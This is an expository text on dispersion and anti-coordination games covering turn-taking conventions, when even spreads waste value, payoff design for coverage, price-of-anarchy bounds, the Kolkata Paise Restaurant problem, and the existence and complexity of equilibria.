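If players keep their actions, whoever gets H first earns 4 in total and the other earns 2, so both favour H and they collide more often. If they swap, each earns 3 whichever action she starts with, so both randomise evenly, which maximises their chance of choosing different actions.

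Agents collide more often when the winner keeps the channel for longer. Suppose that in the channel game a collision costs 1, δ is 0.99, and whoever first transmits alone keeps the channel forever, which is worth 100. By the formula in Cigler and Faltings's 2012 paper, each agent then transmits with probability 100/101, and they collide in about 98% of rounds. The expected payoff is 0, as in a single round, because the expected cost of collisions cancels the expected gain from winning the channel.

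Bhaskar (2000), in *Egalitarianism and efficiency in repeated symmetric games*, states the general result for two players: if identical players must use the same strategy, an efficient equilibrium must be egalitarian. Kuzmics and colleagues prove a numerical limit for their simplest game, in which one prize is available each round and a player gets it if she demands it and the other doesn't. In any equilibrium with identical strategies, neither the player who first gets the prize nor the other can expect more than 3/4 of the available total. More patience doesn't remove this limit, because it also makes the players hold out longer for the better role.

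In a single round, identical players must choose between efficiency and equality, but over many rounds, full efficiency requires equality afterwards. This argument doesn't assume that anyone cares about fairness.

Bullying fails in Bhaskar's equilibria because players who have started to take turns ignore any deviation and carry on. If Ann demands the better action when it is Ben's turn, Ben still takes it, and both get 0 in that round. Bullying works against agents who back off after a collision, as those following the Cigler–Faltings algorithm do.

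The argument for swapping depends on some conflict of interest. If the two actions are worth the same, as in Ann and Ben's original game, keeping and swapping are equally good. Over two rounds, players who use the same convention expect 1.25 each, but if one keeps and the other swaps, they expect only 0.75 each. Neither can tell which convention the other has in mind. Bhaskar points out that even a slight difference in value between the actions removes this problem in the two-round game, because swapping is then better for both.

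With unlimited rounds and a δ above 1/2, the problem returns, because infinitely many ways of sharing give exactly equal payoffs. Kuzmics and colleagues looked for the pattern that stays closest to equal for all sufficiently patient players. Simple alternation slightly favours whoever goes first, because each of her turns comes one round before the other player's. At a δ of 0.9, her lead is about 5% of the total payoff.

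A fairer rule gives each turn to the player who has earned less so far. As players become more patient, this produces the Thue–Morse sequence, which begins A B B A B A A B. To build it, one starts with A and repeatedly appends a copy of the sequence so far with A and B swapped. At a δ of 0.9, the first player ends up only about 0.03% ahead. But the sequence is complicated to follow, and no rule with a fixed amount of memory can generate it. Simple rotation is the least complex rule that is nearly efficient for patient players, and most people used it in the laboratory.

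Lau and Mui (2003), in *Achieving Intertemporal Efficiency and Symmetry through Intratemporal Asymmetry*, study a similar strategy in which two players first randomise independently and then take turns. In some of their games, the outcome with the highest joint payoff is not an equilibrium of the single round.

The egalitarian convention of swapping roles works only for two agents and one resource, because with three agents there are two losers, and they cannot both use the resource next. Cigler and Faltings therefore proposed a "market" convention in 2012, in which agents pay a price for each successful use and value each further use less, so each agent wants a resource at only one value of the shared signal.

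Cigler and Faltings compare conventions by their "price of anonymity", which is the highest total payoff that agents with assigned roles could reach, divided by the total that identical agents reach in equilibrium. If winners keep their resource forever and resources are scarce, this ratio is infinite, because the identical agents earn nothing. The ratio is finite for the market convention with one resource, but someone has to set a price for the resource and collect it. They left open which convention is the most efficient for groups of more than two agents.

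## When does a maximal-dispersion outcome waste value?

Taking turns can make an even spread fair, but it doesn't help if the even spread yields less than an uneven one would. Suppose four agents choose between two actions, and an agent earns 1 only if she is alone on hers. At {2,2}, which is maximally dispersed, nobody earns anything. At {3,1}, one agent earns 1. Whether an even spread wastes value depends on how the payoff falls as more agents choose the same action. To isolate that effect, assume for now that all agents are alike and all actions are alike.

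### The concavity test

As before, f(x) is the payoff to each of x agents on the same action. Together they earn T(x) = x × f(x), with T(0) = 0, and the total payoff to all agents is the sum of T over all actions.

When a k-th agent joins an action, she adds her own payoff f(k), but she also lowers the payoff of the k − 1 agents already there. Her contribution to the total is therefore

T(k) − T(k − 1) = f(k) − (k − 1) × (f(k − 1) − f(k)).

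T is concave if the k-th agent's contribution never rises as k grows, and then no outcome has a larger total than an even spread. If an agent moves from an action with x agents to one with y, where y + 1 < x, the group loses the contribution of an x-th agent and gains that of a (y + 1)-th, which is at least as large. Repeating such moves turns any outcome into an even spread without ever lowering the total.

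If T is not concave, then for some k, a (k + 1)-th agent on an action adds more value than the k-th did. An even split of 2k agents across two actions then wastes value, because moving one agent changes {k, k} to {k + 1, k − 1} and raises the total.

A selfish agent considers only her own payoff, f(k), and ignores the harm she does to others who choose the same action. Selfish agents with strictly falling payoffs therefore settle at an even spread whether or not T is concave.

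Raghavan's *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) uses a family of payoffs that shows both possibilities. Producers choose a type of content to make, and each of x producers of the same type earns 1/x^g, where a larger g means that crowding hurts more. An action's total payoff is x^(1−g), which rises with x if g is below 1, stays flat if g is 1 and falls if g is above 1. The table compares two outcomes for six agents and three actions.

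| Payoff to each of x agents | Total at {2,2,2} | Total at {4,1,1} |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√x (g = 1/2) | 4.24 | 4.00 |
| 1/x (g = 1) | 3 | 3 |
| 1/x² (g = 2) | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 1 if alone, otherwise 0 | 0 | 2 |

If each agent receives 1/x when x agents choose the same action, every action in use yields a total of 1, so all outcomes that leave no action empty have the same total payoff. With six agents and three actions, the even spread {2,2,2} wastes nothing, but its total is no higher than that of {4,1,1}.

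Suppose six agents choose among three actions, and each earns 1/x² when x agents choose the same action. The even spread {2,2,2} yields a third less in total than {4,1,1}, but selfish agents still end up at the even spread. Each agent earns 1/4 at {2,2,2}. At {4,1,1}, the four agents in the crowd earn 1/16 each, and any of them could raise that to 1/4 by switching to one of the other actions. If the agents drew lots for the two uncrowded actions, each would expect to earn 0.375, so before the draw all six would prefer the lottery to the even spread. But the losers would not stay in the crowd unless somebody made them.

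The even spread in this example is nevertheless Pareto-efficient: nobody can gain without someone losing. The same is true of any even spread when f strictly falls and there are at least as many agents as actions. If each agent is assigned the fraction 1/x, where x is the load on her action, the fractions add up to the number of actions in use, which at an even spread is all of them. If somebody's load fell and nobody's rose, the sum would exceed the number of actions, which is impossible.

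### Why the minority game escapes

The original minority game fails the concavity test. With 2k + 1 players, each of the first k players on a side adds 1 to that side's total payoff, the next reduces it by k because the side becomes the majority, and any further player adds 0. The game's maximal-dispersion outcomes are still efficient, because each has k winners and no outcome can have more.

Passing the test guarantees that an even spread is best for every group size, but an even spread can still be best for a particular size when the test fails. In the minority game, this depends on the number of players being odd. With five players, a side wins if it has one or two members. If a sixth player joined and the payoffs stayed the same, the even split {3,3} would earn nothing, while {4,2} would earn 2.

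The graded version that pays each player minus her own choice (+1 or −1) times the sum of all choices passes the test. On a side with x of the n players, each earns n − 2x, so the side's total is nx − 2x², which is concave.

### Payoffs only for a lone agent

When an agent earns 1 if it is alone on its action and 0 otherwise, the first agent on an action adds 1 to the group's total payoff, the second subtracts 1, and any further agent changes nothing. The best place for surplus agents is therefore an action that already has at least two agents.

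With four agents and two actions, {2,2} is an equilibrium because an agent who moved would join two others and still earn nothing. {3,1} is also an equilibrium, because the lone agent would lose her payoff by moving and each of the other three would still share an action after moving. In total, 14 of the 16 outcomes are equilibria. The exceptions are the two in which all four agents choose the same action.

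The outcome {3,1} is a Pareto improvement on {2,2}. If one agent leaves her partner and joins the other pair, the partner's payoff rises from 0 to 1 and nobody's falls. But the agent who moves gains nothing, so she has no reason to move. In {3,1}, an agent in the group of three loses nothing by joining the lone agent, which would reduce the lone agent's payoff to 0. Rosenthal's potential doesn't distinguish the two outcomes, because here it equals the number of actions in use, which is 2 in both. The total payoff in {2,2} is 0, so the agents would do better on average if each chose an action by tossing a fair coin. Half the possible outcomes would then be {3,1}, and the expected total would be 0.5.

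Rules designed to spread agents evenly do harm in this game. Under the extended simple strategy, four agents at {2,2} would stay there forever. At {3,1}, each of the three agents in the crowd would move with probability 1/3, and if any of them did, the lone agent would lose its payoff.

The loss grows when there are many agents and few actions. With n agents and c actions, where n > c, the best outcome puts c − 1 agents on actions of their own and everyone else on the remaining action, for a total payoff of c − 1. An even spread earns only 2c − n when n is between c and 2c, and nothing when n is 2c or more. Every outcome that leaves no action empty is an equilibrium, so both the best outcome and the even spreads that earn nothing are equilibria. The table shows the total payoffs for ten actions.

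| Agents | Even spread | Best outcome | Best outcome if agents can also stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 15 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 9 | 10 |

If agents can stay out for a payoff of 0, the surplus agents no longer have to crowd onto one action, and a single agent can use it. But the option alone doesn't remove the bad equilibria. If a collision also gives each agent 0, two agents who collide gain nothing by leaving, so 20 agents spread two to each of ten actions are still in equilibrium.

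Ruling out wasteful equilibria in the channel game requires a penalty for collisions. With a penalty, every pure equilibrium has one agent on each channel, as Cigler and Faltings point out, because an agent who collides prefers to stop transmitting and a quiet agent prefers to take any free channel. A small penalty therefore raises the total payoff in the worst pure equilibrium from 0 to 10, and no agent incurs it in equilibrium.

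Staying out never gets crowded, like staying at home in El Farol, so the best split is uneven. With 100 agents and ten channels, 90 agents stay out in equilibrium. An even spread over all eleven options would put at least nine agents on every channel, and all of those agents would collide.

### Actions that cost something to open

Crowding can also lower a player's cost. Feldman and Tamir (2012), in *Conflicting congestion effects in resource allocation games*, study jobs that choose among identical machines. A job's cost is the load on its machine plus its share of the machine's activation cost, so each additional job on a machine increases the load but reduces the other jobs' shares of the activation cost. For jobs of equal size, *The Efficiency of Best-Response Dynamics* (2020) gives this cost as x + B/x, where x is the number of jobs on the machine and B is the activation cost.

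A machine with x jobs then costs a total of x² + B, and an idle machine costs nothing. The first job adds 1 + B to the total cost, the second adds 3, the third adds 5, and so on. The concavity test requires that these additions never fall, so B must be at most 2. With a larger B, starting a new machine can cost more than adding a job to one that is already running.

Suppose that six jobs have three machines available and B is 12.

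| Loads | Cost per job | Total cost | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {2,2,2} | 8 | 48 | No |
| {3,3,0} | 7 | 42 | Yes |
| {6,0,0} | 8 | 48 | Yes |

Every job is better off at {3,3,0} than at {2,2,2}, the even spread over all three machines. Selfish jobs leave {2,2,2}, because a job that joins another pair lowers its cost from 8 to 7. But they can also end up too crowded. At {6,0,0}, a job that started a second machine alone would have a cost of 13, so no job moves, although all six would gain if three of them moved together. *The Efficiency of Best-Response Dynamics* shows more generally that, with equal jobs, the loads on the running machines differ by at most one in any equilibrium, and the best equilibrium is one with the most machines running.

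The even spread becomes an equilibrium again if the jobs' owners don't pay for activation. Suppose an organisation pays the activation cost of 12 for each machine, and its staff care only about the load on the machine they use. They will then spread out evenly over all three machines, and the organisation's total cost will be 48 when it could have been 42.

### Why common preferences rule the problem out

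A maximal-dispersion outcome cannot waste value in a dispersion game whose agents have common preferences, because the definition excludes it. If all agents are alike and all actions are alike, every maximal-dispersion outcome is among the best even under the weak definition.

The definition therefore assumes that the group's benefit is greatest when its members spread out. Suppose the four agents who earn something only when alone pooled their earnings. They would have common preferences, but they would rank {3,1} above {2,2}, so their game would not be a dispersion game. Six users who pool payoffs of 1/x don't meet the definition either, because they value {4,1,1} and {2,2,2} equally. If T is strictly concave, so that each additional agent adds less than the one before, every move that spreads the agents out raises the total, and agents who pool their payoffs are playing a strong dispersion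 game.

For selfish agents, a maximal-dispersion outcome is not guaranteed to maximize total payoff, because each agent's preference for a smaller crowd on her own action does not determine the total.

### Payoffs as a design tool

Whether an even spread wastes anything also depends on what the payoffs stand for. When two radio transmissions collide, both messages are lost. But suppose four people search two places, and a finder gets a prize only if nobody else searched the same place. At {2,2}, nobody can win a prize, but the group has still searched both places, so nothing is wasted if the goal is to find things.

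Raghavan makes a similar distinction for markets. When g is above 1, he assumes that producers of the same type compete on price, so customers gain what the producers lose. He therefore measures welfare by the demand that producers serve rather than by what they earn. By that measure, every outcome that leaves no action empty is equally good.

A designer can set payoffs to improve coverage, the total value of the actions chosen by at least one agent. If all actions are alike and every agent can choose any of them, selfish agents will cover as many actions as possible as long as sharing an action gives a lower payoff than being alone on it. The choice of payoffs starts to matter when actions differ in value or agents differ in which actions they can choose.

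Splitting a prize equally can draw too many agents to the most valuable action. In *The Shared Discovery Paradox*, Nakajima (2026) has searchers each open one box to look for a single prize. Suppose there are eight searchers, one box that holds the prize with probability 1/2, and eight others that hold it with probability 1/16 each. If all eight searchers open the likely box and split the prize, each expects 1/16 of it, and nobody gains by switching. They find the prize with probability 1/2, but would find it with probability 15/16 if they opened the likely box and seven others. Nakajima proves that with N searchers, the best possible chance of finding the prize is at most 2 − 1/N times the chance in any equilibrium. The example reaches this bound, which is 1.875 for eight searchers.

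Paying a searcher only if she alone finds the prize removes this loss, because her expected payoff then equals what she adds to the group's chance of success. Nakajima shows that if there are at least as many boxes as searchers, and each box might hold the prize, then in every pure equilibrium the searchers choose different boxes, and those are the most likely ones. He cautions that collusion, risk aversion and disputes over who found what could make such a contract hard to use.

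The same rule, which rewards an agent only when no other agent chooses its action, is best when identical agents can't divide up the actions and must all randomise in the same way. Raghavan analyses two agents choosing between actions worth 3 and 2. If agents who choose the same action split its value equally, each chooses the better action with probability 4/5, and the expected coverage is 3.6. If only a lone agent is rewarded, that probability falls to 3/5 and the expected coverage rises to 3.8, the most that any shared random strategy can achieve.

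Collet and Korman (2018), in *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*, prove that this holds for any number of agents and any values, and that no other rule based only on the load has this property. Fining agents who collide discourages crowding more strongly, but it gives worse coverage for some values.

### The worst equilibrium against the best

Rewarding an agent only when it is alone at a site works less well when agents have different options. Suppose Ann can cover site A or site B, each worth 1, while Ben can cover only site A or do nothing. If Ann covers A and Ben does nothing, Ben would earn nothing by joining her, and Ann has no reason to move to B. This is an equilibrium, but it covers only one site. In a better equilibrium, Ann covers B and Ben covers A.

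If two agents on the same site earned half its value each, Ben would join Ann, and she would leave for B to earn 1 instead of 1/2. Splitting the value therefore removes the bad equilibrium here, but it can create one in other games. Suppose both agents can choose either site and B is worth only 0.4. Each would rather have half of A than all of B, so in the only pure equilibrium both choose A and leave B uncovered.

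Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, show that a designer cannot avoid this trade-off. The designer might be programming drones to watch a wildfire. They choose what share f(j) of a site's value to credit to each of j agents there, without knowing the sites, their values or which agent can reach which site. Ramaswamy and colleagues judge each rule by its price of anarchy and its price of stability. The price of anarchy is the coverage in the worst pure equilibrium as a fraction of the best possible coverage, in the least favourable case. The price of stability is the same fraction for the best pure equilibrium.

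Their formulas give the following guarantees when up to ten agents can choose the same site.

| What each agent on a site is credited with | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| The full value if alone, otherwise nothing | 0.50 | 1 |
| The full value if alone, 1/3 if there are two agents, otherwise nothing | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| The full value if alone, 0.418 if there are two, 0.254 if there are three, and so on | 0.63 | 0.63 |
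| An equal share | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The rule in the third row, which Gairing devised, has the best guarantee for the worst equilibrium. As the possible number of agents on a site grows, that guarantee approaches 1 − 1/e, about 0.632, and the guarantee for the best equilibrium falls to the same figure. Under any rule that guarantees more than half of the best possible coverage in every equilibrium, the best assignment is sometimes not an equilibrium. Equal sharing has lower guarantees than Gairing's rule for both the worst and the best equilibrium. Crediting every agent with the whole group's coverage also guarantees only half of the best possible coverage in the worst equilibrium. In the first example, Ann on A and Ben doing nothing would still be an equilibrium under that rule.

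The best equilibrium matters only if agents can reach it, and Ramaswamy and colleagues cite learning rules that lead agents there. Ramaswamy and colleagues also show that a little more information removes the trade-off. Each agent compares the best uncovered site she could take herself with the best one open to agents she could displace, directly or through a chain of moves. If her own is at least as good, she earns credit only when alone. Otherwise, Gairing's rule applies to her. Ben has no uncovered site of any value, but Ann could move to B, so he gets credit for joining her and she moves to B. Under this combined rule, Gairing's guarantee still holds for the worst equilibrium, and the best assignment is always an equilibrium.

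*The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games* (2021) proves that the trade-off between the quality of the worst and the best equilibrium exists in congestion games generally. *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games* (2024) finds another trade-off when agents have limited time, because the rule with the best guarantee at equilibrium does not have the best guarantee after each agent has moved only once.

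All these guarantees assume that agents can see how many others are on a site. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, prove that if even one agent cannot observe one other, no rule can guarantee more than half of the best possible coverage. The guarantee shrinks as more agents become unable to see the rest. If three agents in a group of ten see only themselves while the others see everyone, the guarantee falls to a quarter. The best available rule then credits an agent only if it sees no one else on its site.

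## What changes when payoffs are graded and actions or agents differ?

A designer who sets the payoffs can steer agents towards sites of different value. When no designer can adjust graded payoffs, agents can use few of the fast rules for spreading out, because most assume win-or-lose payoffs. Danassis and Faltings limited their courtesy rule to win-or-lose payoffs, arguing that in many applications, such as wireless frequencies, agents don't mind which resource they get as long as they get one. They left dispersion games with non-binary payoffs to future research.

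### What win-or-lose payoffs simplify

An agent who earns 1 whenever she is alone on an action doesn't care which action it is. All outcomes with the same number of winners then have the same total payoff, so the agents can settle on any of them, and agents who get equal numbers of turns at winning earn equal payoffs.

When payoffs are win-or-lose, an agent who wins knows that she can stop searching. The freeze rule, the basic simple strategy and the Cigler–Faltings algorithm all rely on this. But if one action is worth 10 and another 2, an agent alone on the action worth 2 can't tell whether the better one is free without trying it, and she may then collide with whoever is there.

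Finally, when agents can only win or lose, the group's total payoff is the number of winners, and nobody has to decide whether one agent's win matters more than another's. Adding up graded payoffs makes sense only if everyone's payoffs are in the same unit.

### Actions of unequal value

Suppose three agents choose between an action worth 10 and an action worth 2, and agents on the same action split its value equally.

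| Agents on the action worth 10 | Agents on the action worth 2 | Payoff to each on the first | Payoff to each on the second | Total | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3.33 | – | 10 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 12 | No |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 12 | No |
| 0 | 3 | – | 0.67 | 2 | No |

Both {2,1} splits are maximally dispersed and have the largest total payoff because both actions are used, but neither split is stable. When two agents share the better action, the third earns 2 and could earn 3.33 by joining them. Her move would lower each of the others' payoffs by 1.67, so she would gain 1.33 while the total fell by 2. The only equilibrium is {3,0}, with all three agents on the better action. The third agent would stay on the worse action only if it were worth at least a third as much as the better one.

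A fee of 2 for using the better action can fix this. The two agents there keep 3 each, and the third would keep only 1.33 by joining them, so she stays where she is. The total is 12 again, including the 4 in fees.

*Competing for Shareable Arms in Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the equilibrium with any number of agents and actions. An action worth v attracts v/z agents, rounded down, where z is the largest number for which these counts add up to at least the total number of agents. In effect, agents keep joining an action as long as everyone on it still gets at least z. In the example z is 3.33, so the better action attracts three agents and the worse one none. The formula assumes that no two possible shares are equal.

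Suppose three actions are worth 1, 0.4 and 0.2, and agents who choose the same action split its value equally. With three agents, two choose the first action and one the second in equilibrium, for a total payoff of 1.4. If one of the two agents on the first action moved to the unused third action, the total would rise to 1.6, but that agent would earn 0.2 instead of 0.5. The number of agents on each action in equilibrium is roughly proportional to its value, as it was for the sticklebacks at the two ends of their tank.

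An even split is also not the best outcome at El Farol, but there selfish choice corrects it. With the payoffs that Polenakis and colleagues use, where a good evening is worth U, an even split leaves ten people at home who could each gain U by going, without hurting anyone. In every pure equilibrium exactly 60 people go, which gives the largest possible total payoff, 60U.

In the mixed equilibrium, the expected total payoff is 0, as in the channel game, even though about 60 people turn up on a typical night.

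### The Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem

Kolkata once had very cheap, fixed-price "Paise Restaurants". Labourers walked to one in their lunch hour, and if it was full they had no time to try another. *The Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem and Resource Utilization* (Chakrabarti, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2007) models this as a game with N agents and N restaurants. Each restaurant serves one customer a day. If several arrive, it picks one at random and the others go without lunch.

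If all agents choose at random in a large city, about 37% of restaurants get no customer, 37% get exactly one and 26% get two or more. A restaurant serves one customer if any arrive, so about 63% of agents eat. Polenakis and colleagues describe a harsher variant in which a restaurant with two or more customers serves nobody, and only about 37% of agents eat.

The agents also agree on a ranking of the restaurants. An agent's expected payoff is the value of the restaurant divided by the number of people who go there, as in the game with values 10 and 2. Chakrabarti and colleagues require the worst restaurant to be worth more than half as much as the best, a condition that the earlier game does not meet. Anyone who shares a restaurant then expects at most half the value of the best one, so she would prefer any empty restaurant. Nobody with a restaurant to herself would gain by joining someone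 else. The pure equilibria are therefore exactly the outcomes in which every agent goes to a different restaurant, which also have the largest total payoff.

So the ranking does not worsen the single-day equilibria, but it can badly hurt agents who keep trying for something better. Chakrabarti and colleagues calculated how many agents eat under several rules for repeated play and confirmed the first, second and last figures in simulations with 1,000 agents.

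| What an agent does the next day | Share of agents who eat |
|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 63% |
| An agent who ate tries the best restaurant; the others choose at random among the rest | 43% |
| An agent who ate chooses among the better-ranked restaurants; the others choose among those ranked the same or lower | 50% |
| An agent who ate returns once and then competes for the best; the others choose among yesterday's empty restaurants | 77% |

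The second rule does worse than pure chance because everyone who ate yesterday goes to the same restaurant today, and only one of them gets lunch. If the restaurants were identical, agents could return to the restaurant where they ate, much as under the basic simple strategy, and everyone would have a place within N days.

Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that full dispersion never lasts when restaurants are ranked, because agents at low-ranked restaurants will want to move up. This assumes that agents are restless. Under their own condition on the restaurants' values, an agent who leaves the worst restaurant to compete with the regular at the best one expects a lower payoff that day, and she gains in the long run only if the regular gives up.

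*Statistics of the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem* (2010) describes the ideal arrangement, in which someone assigns each agent a different restaurant on the first evening and tells her to move to the next one in the ranking each evening after. Every restaurant is then in use every evening, and each agent eats at every restaurant once over N evenings.

### How much selfish choice can cost

The price of anarchy measures such losses. The studies in this section divide the best total by the equilibrium total, the inverse of the fraction used for the drones, so 1 means no loss and larger numbers mean greater losses. For three agents and values of 10 and 2, it is 12/10, or 1.2.

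Xu and colleagues prove that when N agents choose among K actions and those who choose the same action split its value equally, the price of anarchy is at most (N + min{K, N} − 1)/N. In equilibrium, no idle action is worth more than the lowest payoff, or the agent receiving that payoff would switch to it. The lowest payoff is at most 1/N of the equilibrium total, so each idle action is worth at most that much. The best outcome uses at most min{K, N} actions, and the most valuable of them is already in use. The best outcome therefore adds at most min{K, N} − 1 idle actions, which gives the bound.

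For three agents and two actions, the limit is 4/3. The game comes close to this limit when the worse action is worth just under 3.33, since all three agents choose the better one. With at least as many actions as agents, the limit is 2 − 1/N, the same as Nakajima's bound for searchers who split a prize. With 100 agents and two actions, the limit is only 1.01, because agents all avoid the worse action only if it is worth very little.

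This small loss depends on agents knowing the values. *Competitive Multi-armed Bandit Games for Resource Sharing* (2025) studies selfish players who have to learn them. If all N players initially believe that one action is worth more than N times as much as any other, they all choose it, because even a share of it looks better than anything else. They never discover that the other actions are just as good, and the price of anarchy can approach infinity.

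Whether the agents are alike also matters. *Closed Non-atomic Resource Allocation Games* (2020) models populations so large that no single player's choice has a noticeable effect. The price of anarchy is 2 if there is one type of player and infinite if there are several. With one type, charging the right price for each unit of a scarce resource removes the loss, as the fee of 2 did for the three agents.

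### Agents who value the actions differently

Now suppose that Ann and Ben each need an action to themselves and earn nothing if they collide.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's value | 10 | 1 |
| Ben's value | 9 | 8 |

If Ann takes action 1 and Ben takes action 2, their payoffs total 18. If they swap, Ann earns 1 and Ben earns 9, for a total of 10. Both outcomes are maximally dispersed, and both are equilibria. In the lower-total outcome, Ann would prefer to have action 1 but would collide with Ben if she switched to it, and Ben already has the action he prefers.

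With other values, the loss can be arbitrarily large. If Ben's values were 0.02 and 0.01 and Ann's were 10 and 0.01, the bad equilibrium would be worth a total of 0.03 and the good one 10.01.

If agents who chose the same action split its value, the bad equilibrium in the table would disappear, as it did when Ann and Ben covered sites. Ann would join Ben on action 1 and get 5, and Ben would then move to action 2 and get 8.

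Agents can also differ in how often they act. Arroues-Paykin, Boursier and Perchet (2026), in *Approximating Optimal Policies in Heterogeneous Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits*, study devices that each wake up at random with their own fixed probability and transmit on an assigned channel. A message gets through only if exactly one device on the channel is awake. Adding a device to a channel raises the chance of a successful message only while the sum of p/(1 − p) over the devices already there is below 1, where p is each device's probability of being awake. One device that is awake half the time brings the sum to 1, as do nine devices that are each awake a tenth of the time.

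When agents differ, the number of agents on each action is a poor guide to the best split. Suppose two equal channels are shared by one device that is awake half the time and three that are each awake a tenth of the time. An even {2,2} split delivers 0.68 messages per round on average, while leaving the busy device alone and putting the other three together delivers 0.74. Selfish devices would reach the better split on their own, because a quiet device sharing with the busy one gets through in 5% of rounds but would get through in 8.1% if it joined the other two quiet devices.

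Selfish devices don't always do so well. Suppose two devices are each awake 99% of the time, and the channels are worth 1 and 0.005. Each device prefers the good channel even though the other is nearly always on it, because a 1% chance of earning 1 is worth more than an almost certain 0.005. Together they earn about 0.02 per round, a fiftieth of what they could earn on separate channels. Arroues-Paykin and colleagues show that the price of anarchy is unbounded in general, but can be bounded under assumptions about the channels' values and the devices' total activity.

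Arroues-Paykin and colleagues prove that finding the best assignment is NP-hard, even for a planner who knows everything. A method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. One of these is deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into triples with equal sums.

A simple greedy method takes the devices one by one and puts each on the channel where it adds most. It always achieves at least 1/e of the best possible result, about 37%, and at least 61% if the planner starts with the most active devices. If no device is awake more than a tenth of the time, the guarantee rises to 90%, whatever the order. When all devices are equally active, the method is optimal.

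### Does a stable outcome still exist?

Rosenthal's potential requires all agents on an action to get the same payoff. Milchtaich proved that a pure equilibrium exists even when agents get different payoffs from the same action, as long as each agent picks one action and her payoff never rises with the number of others who pick it.

His proof builds the equilibrium by adding agents one at a time. Each newcomer takes her best available action, which then holds one more agent than before. Only the agents already on that action can be worse off, so only they may now want to leave. If one does, she moves to her own best action, which then holds the extra agent instead. An agent who has moved in this chain never wants to move again, because when she chose her new action, it was at its most crowded and all the others were at their least crowded. The chain therefore ends after at most one move per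 agent, and adding all n agents takes at most n(n + 1)/2 steps, or 5,050 for 100 agents.

Agents who are all present from the start and move one at a time can cycle. Milchtaich's example has three agents and three actions, and each agent has a favourite action, a second choice and one she never wants. Suppose a favourite is worth 4 alone and 1 if shared, and a second choice is worth 3 alone and 2 if shared. Ann's favourite is action 3 and her second choice is action 2. Ben's are actions 1 and 3, and Carol's are actions 2 and 1, in that order.

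| Move | Mover's payoff | Actions of Ann, Ben and Carol afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2, 1, 1 |
| Ann goes to 3 | 3 → 4 | 3, 1, 1 |
| Ben goes to 3 | 1 → 2 | 3, 3, 1 |
| Carol goes to 2 | 3 → 4 | 3, 3, 2 |
| Ann goes to 2 | 1 → 2 | 2, 3, 2 |
| Ben goes to 1 | 3 → 4 | 2, 1, 2 |
| Carol goes to 1 | 1 → 2 | 2, 1, 1 |

Every move is the mover's best reply, yet after six moves the agents are back where they began. The cycle lasts only if they move in this order. Milchtaich proved that from any starting point some sequence of best replies leads to an equilibrium, so agents who move in random order reach one with probability 1. This game has two equilibria. In one, each agent has her favourite to herself, and in the other, each has her second choice, which is worse for all three. Moving in random order does not guarantee that they reach the better one.

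Such cycles are impossible with only two actions. *Nash Equilibria in Two-Resource Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, by Khanchouche, Sbabou and colleagues, gives a short method for finding all the pure equilibria in that case.

A pure equilibrium may not exist if agents also differ in size, as a large job takes up more of a server than a small one. In an example from Milchtaich, three agents of sizes 1, 2 and 3 choose among three actions. Each agent has two sensible choices and always wants to make the opposite choice to the agent before her in a circle. Three agents in a circle can't all be opposite to their neighbours, so the game has no pure equilibrium. A pure equilibrium always exists if agents of different sizes agree on the payoffs or have only two actions.

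### How hard is it to find?

Danassis and Faltings write that deciding whether an anti-coordination game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete. That result holds for the much larger class of anonymous games, in which an agent's payoff depends on how many others choose each action but not on who they are. In these games, an action's payoff can rise as more agents choose it, or depend on how many choose other actions. Brandt, Fischer and Holzer (2008), in *Symmetries and the Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibrium*, show that the problem is hard when the number of actions grows in proportion to the number of players, and easy when the number of actions is fixed.

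Milchtaich proved that when selfish agents prefer fewer others on their own action, an equilibrium always exists and adding agents one at a time finds it quickly. *Computing Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2007) cites this result as one of the easy cases. It adds that if no single player's choice affects the others much, any anonymous game has an approximate pure equilibrium that can be found quickly.

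Every game has a mixed equilibrium, but *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2014) proves that with seven or more actions, finding a very close approximation to one is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD, for which nobody knows a fast general method. This result is about anonymous games in general, not dispersion games specifically.

Someone who knows all the values can also easily compute the best way to give each agent a different action. This is the assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves. The remaining difficulty is getting close to that solution when no one knows all the values and the agents cannot talk.

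### Giving way according to what one would lose

The back-off rules for win-or-lose payoffs make every agent equally likely to give way. If Ann and Ben both start on action 1 and back off with the same probability, each is equally likely to keep it, and their total payoff averages 14. *Anytime Heuristic for Weighted Matching Through Altruism-Inspired Behavior* (Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, 2019) proposes a rule called ALMA that favours the agent with more to lose.

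Each agent ranks the actions by how much she values them and starts with her favourite. If she collides, she calculates how much she would lose, on a scale from 0 to 1, by switching to the next action on her list. The greater this loss, the less likely she is to back off. If she does back off, she checks the next action and claims it if it is free.

With values divided by 10, Ann would lose 0.9 by giving up action 1, and Ben would lose 0.1. Under one of the formulas that Danassis and colleagues tested, Ann backs off with probability 0.1 and Ben with probability 0.9. If exactly one of them backs off in the first collision, it is Ben about 99% of the time.

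Danassis and colleagues prove that the expected time until all agents have settled grows with the logarithm of the number of agents and the square of the number of resources. If each agent wants only a limited number of resources and each resource attracts a limited number of agents, the expected time for any one agent to settle doesn't depend on the size of the system. For example, a taxi driver looks only for nearby passengers, so the size of the city doesn't affect how long she should expect to take.

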